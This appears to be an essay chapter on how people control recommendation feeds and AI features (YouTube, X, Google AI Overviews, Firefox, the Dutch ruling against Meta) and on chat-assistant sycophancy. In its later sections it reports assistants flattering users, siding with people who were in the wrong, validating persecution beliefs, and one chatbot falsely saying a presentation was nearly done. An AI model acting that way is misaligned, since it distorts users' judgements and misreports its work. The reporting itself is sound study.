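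### Buttons, instructions and other people's rankings

Platforms give people some ways to steer their recommendations. YouTube has a dislike button and an option to stop recommending a channel. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested such controls with data from 22,722 volunteers. DataEthics.eu, for which McCrosky also writes, reported in *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective* that the data covered more than 560 million recommended videos. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reported that the tools cut unwanted recommendations by almost half at best and had the opposite effect at worst.

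A YouTube spokesperson objected that the study failed to "take into account how our systems actually work" (Bonggolto, *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). The objection may have some merit, since a person who dislikes one video about knives hasn't said whether the problem was the knives, the presenter or the length. But users can't know how the company will interpret a button press, and if half of what they reject keeps coming back, they may reasonably stop pressing. The figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may not apply to its current controls.

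The effect of such a button depends on its weight in the ranking formula and on how much each press changes the software's predictions. With the 2023 weights, the insult in Ines's feed scored 0.55 higher than the photograph. If a predicted press of "not interested" had a weight of −50, the insult would drop below the photograph once its predicted chance of a press was just over one percentage point higher than the photograph's. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that Twitter did give negative feedback a high weight, and advised people to spend a little time using it. But if Ines rejects the insult and the software barely changes its prediction for the next insult, about parking, her press will have had almost no effect.

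X has since become more open about how its feed works. It published new code on January 20, 2026, and Elon Musk had promised new releases every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. After an update in May, xAI listed followed topics among the information the system uses. Following a topic shows what a person wants more clearly than a click does, but the system uses it as one more input to a model that still predicts engagement. A person who reads the code can learn what the feed optimizes for in general, but not which prediction put a particular insult at the top of her screen.

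Instructions in plain language can be more exact. If a feed accepts them, Ines can type that she wants fewer arguments and more posts from people she has met. Language models can already do the sorting this requires, as they did in both re-ranking experiments. The result depends on how the company combines the instruction with the other ranking signals. If the instruction is one more term in the sum, it has to move the scores by more than 0.55 to get the photograph above the insult, and a post that is even more likely to provoke a reply could still rank above the photograph. If the instruction works as a filter, it will apply whatever the scores are, though Ines may delete it if the feed becomes dull. The Twitter audit also suggests that people who get exactly what they ask for may hear less from those they disagree with.

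People could also choose a ranking made by somebody other than the platform. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that this can work on three sites at once for months. But its extension couldn't change feeds in mobile apps, and most people use social media on their phones, so in practice a user-chosen feed in an app depends on the platform allowing it. An outside ranking also isn't automatically better. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning browser plug-in that relies only on clicks will make the same mistakes as the company.

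The simplest way for people to control their feed is to turn off the ranking and read the latest posts from the accounts they follow. X offers this option, and European law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way changed little.

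The accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This is a milder version of the problem of a machine that changes the preferences it serves, since some of these people may have been glad to discover the accounts. But anyone who wanted their old feed back would have to review the accounts they follow as well as change the setting.

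## Switching AI off: Firefox, web search and the Dutch ruling against Meta

People who dislike the ranking on X can turn it off, but many of the AI features that software companies have added to familiar products in the past few years launched without an off setting.

In 2023, Google began testing short answers written by a language model above its usual search results, at first only for volunteers who signed up for Search Labs, its programme for experiments. On May 14, 2024, Google began showing the answers to everyone in the US as AI Overviews, according to CNET's *You Can't Turn Off Google AI Overviews, but There Are Workarounds*. Volunteers kept their old switch, but turning it off no longer removed the answers from ordinary searches. 9to5Google (2024) reported that Google would instead add a "Web" filter that shows only links. People soon filled Google's support forum with requests for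 an off switch, and Google quickly locked their posts, according to ZDNET's *How to avoid AI Overviews in Google Search*.

Microsoft went further with its assistant, Copilot. Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* describes how Microsoft began installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app without asking on Windows computers that had its office programs. Windows 11 pinned Copilot to the taskbar, and new laptops had a key that launched it. In 2026, Microsoft announced that it was pulling Copilot back from the Windows features Photos, Notepad, the Snipping Tool and Widgets.

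Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, which competes with Microsoft's Edge, so it has a reason to present Microsoft's conduct unfavourably. Microsoft's notices to administrators confirm that the automatic installation began in autumn 2025, but Mozilla omits that administrators could block the app for their organisations and that Microsoft exempted the European Economic Area. Microsoft described its retreat as being more "intentional" about Copilot, which Mozilla interprets as an admission that Microsoft had put its business ahead of its customers. The retreat was only partial, since nothing in Mozilla's account suggests that the automatic installations stopped.

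### What Google refused in November 2026

Google's refusal to let people turn off AI Overviews predates the headlines of November 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* records that Google told users in 2024 that the feature "can't be turned off". Google's current help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, gives the same answer and points people to the Web filter. In October 2026, Corbett (2026) offered only workarounds in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*.

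The November announcement concerned American schools. In August, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use its classroom software. Within weeks, the New York and Los Angeles school districts announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI, although New York's was less strict for high schools. Google responded on November 3 in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), promising that Gemini and Search would be "entirely off for K-12 student accounts until school administrators explicitly turn them on", as quoted in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* (Farrell, 2026).

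The Associated Press noted in *Los Angeles Schools Block Google's AI Features, Consider Dropping Tech Giant's Products* (2026) that the post didn't explicitly say schools couldn't have Search without AI. Chris Phillips, who wrote the post and runs Google's education business, told *The New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that pupils at schools that banned AI would lose access to Search. The change is due early in 2027, according to Goldstein and Singer in *Google will turn off search for schools in US that reject AI*.

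Google called this "more choice, not less", a claim that Tangermann (2026) rejected in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. Google has a point about the default, because a school that does nothing will have no AI, but a school can't choose Search without AI. Google's claim that the two are inseparable is doubtful, since its Web filter shows results without AI Overviews. Los Angeles removed the overviews from pupils' devices with another company's filter, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAUSD blocks Google AI, despite tech giant's move to pressure schools* (2026). Google may well use AI throughout its search engine, but schools were asking it to remove the written answer, and the links still work without that.

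Tracy Pizzo, who used to work on education at Google, suspects a legal motive. Publishers had brought antitrust suits against Google, arguing that AI Overviews was a separate product from Search, and a judge dismissed them after deciding that the two were integrated. Letting schools switch off AI Overviews might be evidence that the two are separate. Carrillo put this theory to antitrust experts in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, and they weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss it. Google didn't answer questions about it.

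Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026) reports that New York had blocked Google's AI on school devices by December 3, using a workaround the city wouldn't describe. Other software companies had turned off their AI features when the city asked. A city official said they did so mainly for money, since the city buys software only from companies that follow its policies. Los Angeles, with half a million pupils, can threaten to change its default search engine "literally overnight", its chief information officer told a school board committee. Ines can change hers too, but losing one user wouldn't put pressure on Google.

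### Bing's switch

Microsoft took a different approach to search in the same month by releasing a browser extension that turns off AI features in Bing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search, releases new tools* (November 12, 2026). The headline overstates what Microsoft admitted. In the quoted passages, Microsoft said that people want to choose whether a search involves AI, not that they don't want AI.

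Bing's website has no such setting. Microsoft's extension works in Chrome and Edge, but installing it also makes Bing the browser's default search engine. People can instead add "-ai" to the end of a search, but they have to do so every time.

| Control | What it removes | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Web filter | AI Overviews and everything else except links | One search |
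| Bing's "-ai" tag | AI features in Bing's results | One search |
| Bing's extension | AI features in Bing's results | Until the user changes it |
| Firefox's block on AI | All AI features in the browser | Until the user changes it, including after updates |

### Firefox's AI Controls

Firefox got a switch for turning off AI because its users were angry. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), Mozilla's chief executive, recalls discussing plans to bring AI into the browser in interviews before the company announced his appointment. Although he said the features would be optional, users objected strongly. One of his first decisions was to speed up work on what people called the "kill switch". He admits he was also getting annoyed by AI appearing everywhere.

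The result, AI Controls, arrived in Firefox 148 in 2026. A panel in the browser's settings has one switch that blocks every AI feature and separate controls for each one. The features include on-device translation, suggestions for grouping tabs, and descriptions of images in PDF files. Firefox keeps the user's choices when it updates.

Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used" the switch. In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. People were more likely to turn off features that felt close to generative AI, while most found value in features like translation. If the two groups don't overlap, about three quarters of the people who turned anything off kept some of the AI. This suggests that even people who look for the switch often object to particular features rather than to AI in general.

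The essay gives no number of users and no exact period. If the percentages come from usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla, they also leave out people who have turned that reporting off, who may be especially keen to block AI.

### Four readings of 1%

The low figure might mean that people don't mind the AI features, don't know about the switch, keep the default setting, or are glad to have the switch without wanting to use it. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults weren't confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. But people who distrust AI companies can still like having a web page translated.

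The share of people who block AI is the product of three numbers: the share who want it off, the share of that group who know about the switch, and the share of those who know about it who then use it. Very different combinations can give the same result. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the last two columns show what would happen if Mozilla told every user about the switch, or made every user choose between on and off.

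| Reading | Want AI off | Know about the switch | Use it if they know | Block AI now | After telling everyone | If everyone had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People don't mind | 1.25% | 100% | 80% | 1% | 1% | 1.25% |
| People don't know | 25% | 5% | 80% | 1% | 20% | 25% |
| People keep the default | 25% | 80% | 5% | 1% | 1.25% | 25% |

Mozilla could therefore distinguish these three explanations with two experiments. It could notify a random group of users about AI Controls, and ask another random group to choose whether to block AI when they install Firefox, with no answer selected in advance. If many more people block AI after the notice, ignorance of the controls was the main reason for the low figure. If the notice has little effect but many more people block AI when asked during installation, the default was the main reason. Mozilla could also count how many people open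 the panel and leave everything on, which would be better evidence of contentment than the behaviour of people who have never seen it.

Research on other choices gives some reason to suspect the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when donating was the default. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. The first default had apparently held back many people who were willing to donate. The choices were hypothetical, but changing them took almost no effort, while a Firefox user has to find a settings panel. People may also treat a default as the maker's recommendation.

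Another, fairly innocent explanation for the low figure is that people have little reason to look for a way to block an AI feature that does nothing until they click on it. Google's overviews appear whether or not anyone asks for them, so people might well use a switch in Google Search more than the one in Firefox. Each of the three readings is probably true of some Firefox users, but we can't tell how many from the 1% figure alone.

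The fourth reading is harder to test because click records don't show whether people value an option they don't use. Enzor-DeMeo favours this reading, concluding from the episode that having a way out is "the most important thing". He may be right, but the figures would be the same if most users were indifferent to the switch. A better test would offer people two otherwise identical browsers, one with the switch and one slightly faster without it, and measure how much speed they would give up to keep a switch they don't intend to use.

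### Does an unused switch add to autonomy?

Raz's condition of adequate options suggests that an off switch can matter even if it is never used, because a person needs to have the options rather than take them all. If Ines knows that she can block AI in her browser and leaves it on, she has decided to use it. Without the switch, her browser might look the same, but she would have had no say in it, and Wall would also count that as a loss.

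But the switch does this only for people who know about it or could easily find it. If the second reading of the 1% is right, the switch has added little to most users' autonomy so far. It may still benefit them indirectly, because Mozilla now has to consider that an irritating new feature could lead many people to use the panel.

Raz was also concerned with options that shape a life. Choosing whether a browser suggests names for tab groups is closer to the trivial choices of his Man in the Pit, so a single switch of this kind can't matter much. The loss is larger when someone wants to write and search without AI and every product they depend on makes this difficult. Even then, Raz thought people need an adequate range of options, not every option they might want. A school that can easily move to another search engine may have enough options even if Google concedes nothing, but New York's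 schools rely so heavily on Google's classroom software that leaving would be hard.

### Feeds without profiling under European law

EU law already requires some switches, though for feeds rather than for AI features in general. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms that recommend or rank content must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in deciding what people see, and why. They must also describe any options people have for changing those criteria. If a platform offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the ranking appears.

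Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommendation systems, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A feed that showed everyone the most popular posts would qualify, because the option doesn't have to be chronological.

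Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but when people who chose one closed the app or moved to another part of it, Meta's profiled feed came back. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in Amsterdam, arguing that the choice had to be easy to find and had to last. It used a fast procedure because a Dutch parliamentary election was coming up on October 29, 2025.

The judge ruled against Meta on October 2, reasoning that the Digital Services Act is meant to give people real autonomy and control over how platforms present information to them, and that a choice that doesn't persist works against that purpose. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to choose the feed without profiling about 3,650 times a year, while someone who prefers Meta's default would never have to choose. Most people would presumably give up, and Meta's records would then seem to show that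 they prefer profiling.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the option directly and easily accessible to Dutch users and to keep their choice when they reopen the app or move around in it. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta earned more than that maximum in revenue every twenty minutes in 2024, so the threat of further litigation may have mattered more than the fine.

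Meta said it would appeal. It argued that it had already changed its apps to comply with the law, and that such questions belong to the European Commission and EU regulators rather than national courts. The second argument has some force, because courts in 27 countries could interpret the same article differently. But if only regulators could act, users would have to wait for them, and a ruling after the election would have come too late to help Dutch voters.

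The ruling can't simply be extended to AI Overviews or Copilot, because Articles 27 and 38 concern how platforms choose and rank content. An AI summary that doesn't depend on profiling seems to satisfy Article 38 even if users can't turn it off. The planned Digital Fairness Act might cover more, since the Commission wants it to deal with manipulative and addictive design. The Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could give anyone rights.

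### The burden of opting out

Critics of opt-outs point out that they make work for users and leave the default unchanged. The Dutch ruling is open to this criticism, because Meta may still show everyone the profiled feed until they ask for a different one. The criticism also applies to how Google handles the images and recordings that people upload to its search tools. According to Engadget's *Google is adding a new way to opt out*, Google automatically enrolled people in a policy that let it train AI on these uploads, and anyone who wanted to refuse had to search through their settings. Google later announced, in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, a setting that lets people keep their search history while refusing to have their future activity used for training. But Ines would still have to find this setting, and it wouldn't remove any AI Overviews.

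If a choice lasts, the work is modest. Ines could change the settings on ten products in less than an hour, at five minutes each. The work becomes a burden when settings reset or companies keep adding features, especially for people who aren't comfortable with technology. In October 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training*. The need for such a guide is some evidence for the critics.

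Turning everything off by default has drawbacks too. People tend to leave default settings alone, so many who would benefit from translation would never find it, and blind readers might miss the image descriptions in PDF files. Asking everyone to choose would avoid leaving unwanted features on or useful ones off, but cookie banners show that people often click through without reading when every website asks. It seems reasonable to ask only about features that write text on a person's behalf or send their data elsewhere, and to leave on-device translation enabled.

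Ines would have even less to do if many products obeyed a single choice. A browser can already send websites a signal called Global Privacy Control, which tells them not to sell the user's data, and California law requires businesses to honour it. A similar signal would let her refuse generative AI once, though companies that install AI without asking would probably ignore it unless a law made them comply.

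## Chat assistants: approval as a training signal and the handing over of judgement

Most people who use chat assistants choose to use them, so an off switch gives them little additional control. They decide when to open the assistant and what to ask it, but its developer has already influenced which answers it tends to give, partly by training it to produce answers that people rate highly.

### How a rating becomes a reward

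Suppose Ines has quarrelled with her brother, who said she wasn't doing enough for their mother. She hasn't answered his messages for a week, and she asks a chat assistant whether she was right to stop replying. The assistant might assure her that she was protecting herself, or it might point out that he may be exhausted and suggest ringing him tonight.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of training an assistant to choose between such replies. A company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. It collects people's judgements of the model's answers and uses them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The assistant then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the company adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Companies now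 also train assistants on material generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central.

This process can exaggerate what people prefer. In a common version, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the reassuring reply, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.41. Training then raises the score while penalising the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the assistant giving the reassuring reply by *e* to the power of the gap divided by β, which is about 58 when β is 0.1. An assistant that used to write the two replies equally often would now write the reassuring one 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

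A rating is closer to a stated preference than a click is, because the user has to make a judgement. But Ines rates the reply within a minute of reading it, before she has spoken to her brother. Her approval is therefore a proxy for good advice, and it doesn't reflect what happens after she closes the app, including how things turn out for him.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, this kind of training went wrong in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Its developer, OpenAI, finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company could see the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on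 Monday.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each person, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives the frank reply to Ines 0.7 and the reassuring one 0.5, while the signal from the thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The frank reply wins on the main signal alone, but if the company adds the two signals with equal weight, the reassuring reply wins by 1.3 to 1.2. Someone at the company has to choose those weights, just as someone at Twitter had to decide how many likes a reply was worth.

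The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

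The trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to evaluate it. If people approve of flattery, both steps favour it. The testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than users' approval.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities. In the longer account, it also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update, so people who noticed the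 flattery had no way of knowing that the company had changed the rewards. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and the longer one calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the signal caused.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, which set off more protests. Critics thought GPT-4o was still too agreeable and that the protests showed how unhealthy users' attachment to it had become.

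The protesters had better evidence for their preference than someone pressing a thumbs-up button. Many had used GPT-4o for months and could compare it with its successor, and some valued it for its writing. But a product that reassures people every day can also shape how much reassurance they want. It seems fair to apply Christman's test of autonomy, which is whether they would still want the model if they saw how its developer had trained it to please them. Some surely would. OpenAI let those people keep GPT-4o for a few months by offering it as an option, without making it the default for everyone else.

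### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI withdrew one unusually sycophantic update, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reported the same tendency in a range of assistants. The researchers put 11,587 prompts to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did.

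Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

They also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and report an endorsement rate of 47%. That rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side. For the median model, those made up 1,432 of the 6,560, so only about one reply in ten endorsed the act outright. The replies that took no side may still have done harm, because Cheng and colleagues found in their work with participants that people often read neutral replies as approval.

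Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the model to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial assistants do. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on ratings from 1 to 7.

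| | First imagined conflict experiment (804 people) | Second imagined conflict experiment (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

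Participants therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and they trusted its source more. Training an assistant on their ratings would make it more sycophantic.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to their judgements. The replies' content may better explain their influence, because the sycophantic ones were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's view. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", although they had given it only their side.

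Every participant in the experiments got either endorsement or criticism. Some of the difference must come from criticism making people doubt themselves, but we can't tell how much without a neutral condition. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflicts, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation, so we don't know whether participants later acted on them.

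### One week of conversations with Claude

Experiments like these show what can happen when researchers assign people to a sycophantic model. To find out how often something similar happens in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between December 12 and 19, 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

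1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. their value judgements are inauthentic, meaning out of keeping with their own values;
3. their actions, or actions taken for them, don't fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but, under pressure she doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs matter more than the forest. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her comment to the planners. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, her action no longer fits her values. Each distortion could also work against the development, so the definition doesn't favour conservation.

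Someone can lose a skill without becoming disempowered in this sense. Sharma and colleagues give the example of forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. A person can also get a lot done and still be disempowered, if she does it for reasons that aren't her own.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They used AI models to read the conversations, which kept private messages from human readers. A small model first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" would count as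 mild for actions, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life would count as severe. The larger model also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user's regret, and wrote summaries that software grouped into patterns.

| What the AI rater found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
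| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% | 1 in 12 |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% | fewer than 1 in 100 |

The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude were about software development. For someone like Ines, who asks about her family, the 8% figure is more relevant.

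In the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, a user suggested something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on that. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In another, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back full of regret. According to the summaries, they typically made remarks such as "It wasn't me".

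These figures could overstate or understate the harm. A conversation with disempowerment potential did not necessarily cause harm, and many people who asked for a script may have been glad of it. But the researchers could detect regret only if a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they consider their rates of actual distortion a probable lower bound. They also studied conversations rather than people, so twelve worrying conversations could belong to twelve people or to one.

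The ratings came from an AI model in the same family as the model it was judging. Sharma and colleagues checked it against human raters and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because one level separates mild, which the 8% figure excludes, from moderate, which it includes. The lead author and one other author worked at Anthropic, so the company was also studying its own product, though it published results that reflect poorly on Claude. The team released its prompts so that others could repeat the analysis on other assistants, but until someone does, the rates apply only to Claude in one week of December.

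### What people approved of

Sharma and colleagues then examined whether people dislike such conversations, using more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

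Ratings were much lower when there were signs that someone had already acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own. These users had often noticed and said so. But ratings were above average when someone had adopted a false belief. A company can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that people recognise, but not false beliefs, because a person who realised a belief was false would no longer hold it.

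This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't explain the rise, which may have come from the release of new models, a greater willingness to confide in Claude, or a change in who left ratings.

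The researchers then tested whether a preference model would pass the users' tastes on to an assistant. They created 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best reply. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them.

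That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, presumably because the preference model had learned from more than raw approval, but it still means that optimising for this model wouldn't get rid of the problem. The test was also noisy, because the AI model that classified the replies sometimes changed its verdict on identical advice because of an added phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy that classifier might learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

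### People who feel more capable

Interviews with people who use chat assistants every day give a much more positive picture. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and interviewers then spent about two hours with them at home or at work. Most used ChatGPT as their main assistant.

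Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. This is broader than what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. Some gains were practical, such as fixing a door, while others involved thinking more clearly, handling emotions or getting on with people. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about autism services learned enough to question his son's clinicians, and no longer felt "out of control". Fewer people described gains like his, in dealing with institutions, than gains in their private lives.

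These feelings mattered more to them than whether the assistant was reliable. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

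Participants had worries too. An American called Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Many feared becoming dependent, and few thought their own gains gave them any influence over how AI would affect society. But they didn't plan to use AI less.

Beacock and colleagues recruited active daily users, so people who had tried an assistant and given up were unlikely to be among them. The interviews also can't show whether participants who felt more capable actually were, as the researchers stress. Google, which sells a chat assistant, funded the work and employed four of the nine authors, including the lead author. That is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the study, as it is for Anthropic's study.

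The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Sharma and colleagues examined individual conversations for false beliefs and for judgements and actions that weren't the person's own. Beacock and colleagues asked people how their lives had changed over months. Suppose Ines has two conversations a week about her family, and 8% of them carry a moderate or severe risk. That makes about eight a year. She could get some bad advice in those and still be right that the assistant had helped her overall.

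The two studies might sometimes be describing the same event. Angela, a New Yorker with several jobs and little support from family or friends, credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If the chatbot helped her see her situation accurately, those are real gains. If it had only her side of the story and told her what she wanted to hear, a rater reading the transcripts might find severe distortion of her value judgements. Angela would report more agency in either case, and we can't tell from the interviews which happened.

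Participants with unpredictable lives, like Angela, used AI for more intimate matters and reported the largest gains. In the Claude conversations, both disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable. So the people who feel they gain most from an assistant may also be the easiest for it to mislead, and they are likely to have fewer friends who would tell them they were being misled.

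### Scoring assistants on their support for agency

If approval is a poor guide, developers need another way to tell whether an assistant supports its users' agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to test this. For each of six behaviours, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored every reply, starting at ten points and subtracting points for faults on a list. For example, if a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer, the assistant loses seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

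| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial information the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Helps with the user's odd priorities instead of arguing for normal ones | 42% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out an error the user hasn't asked about | 40% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Hands a major life decision back to the user | 39% |
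| Encourage Learning | Helps the user work out an answer | 34% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33% |

Scores varied a lot between companies. Anthropic's models averaged 60% on handing back important decisions, while xAI's averaged 18%. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. When an imaginary user in that test cared enough about palindromes, for example, to give up money for them, Anthropic's models tended to steer the user back towards the money.

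Newer models weren't reliably better. They asked clarifying questions far more often than older ones, but the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from about 90% to between 12% and 24% within one generation. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that models don't automatically come to support agency as they become more capable. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are more useful as evidence for this conclusion than for choosing an assistant.

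It is also unclear what the scores mean. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they agreed only weakly, and the AI scorer was usually closer to their average than an individual rater was. Much of the disagreement is probably about agency itself. Ines, for example, may know that her request is vague and still prefer a quick guess to a question. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this, and warn developers against treating the scores as a target. An assistant that maximised them might be exhausting to use.

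### Can someone freely choose to defer?

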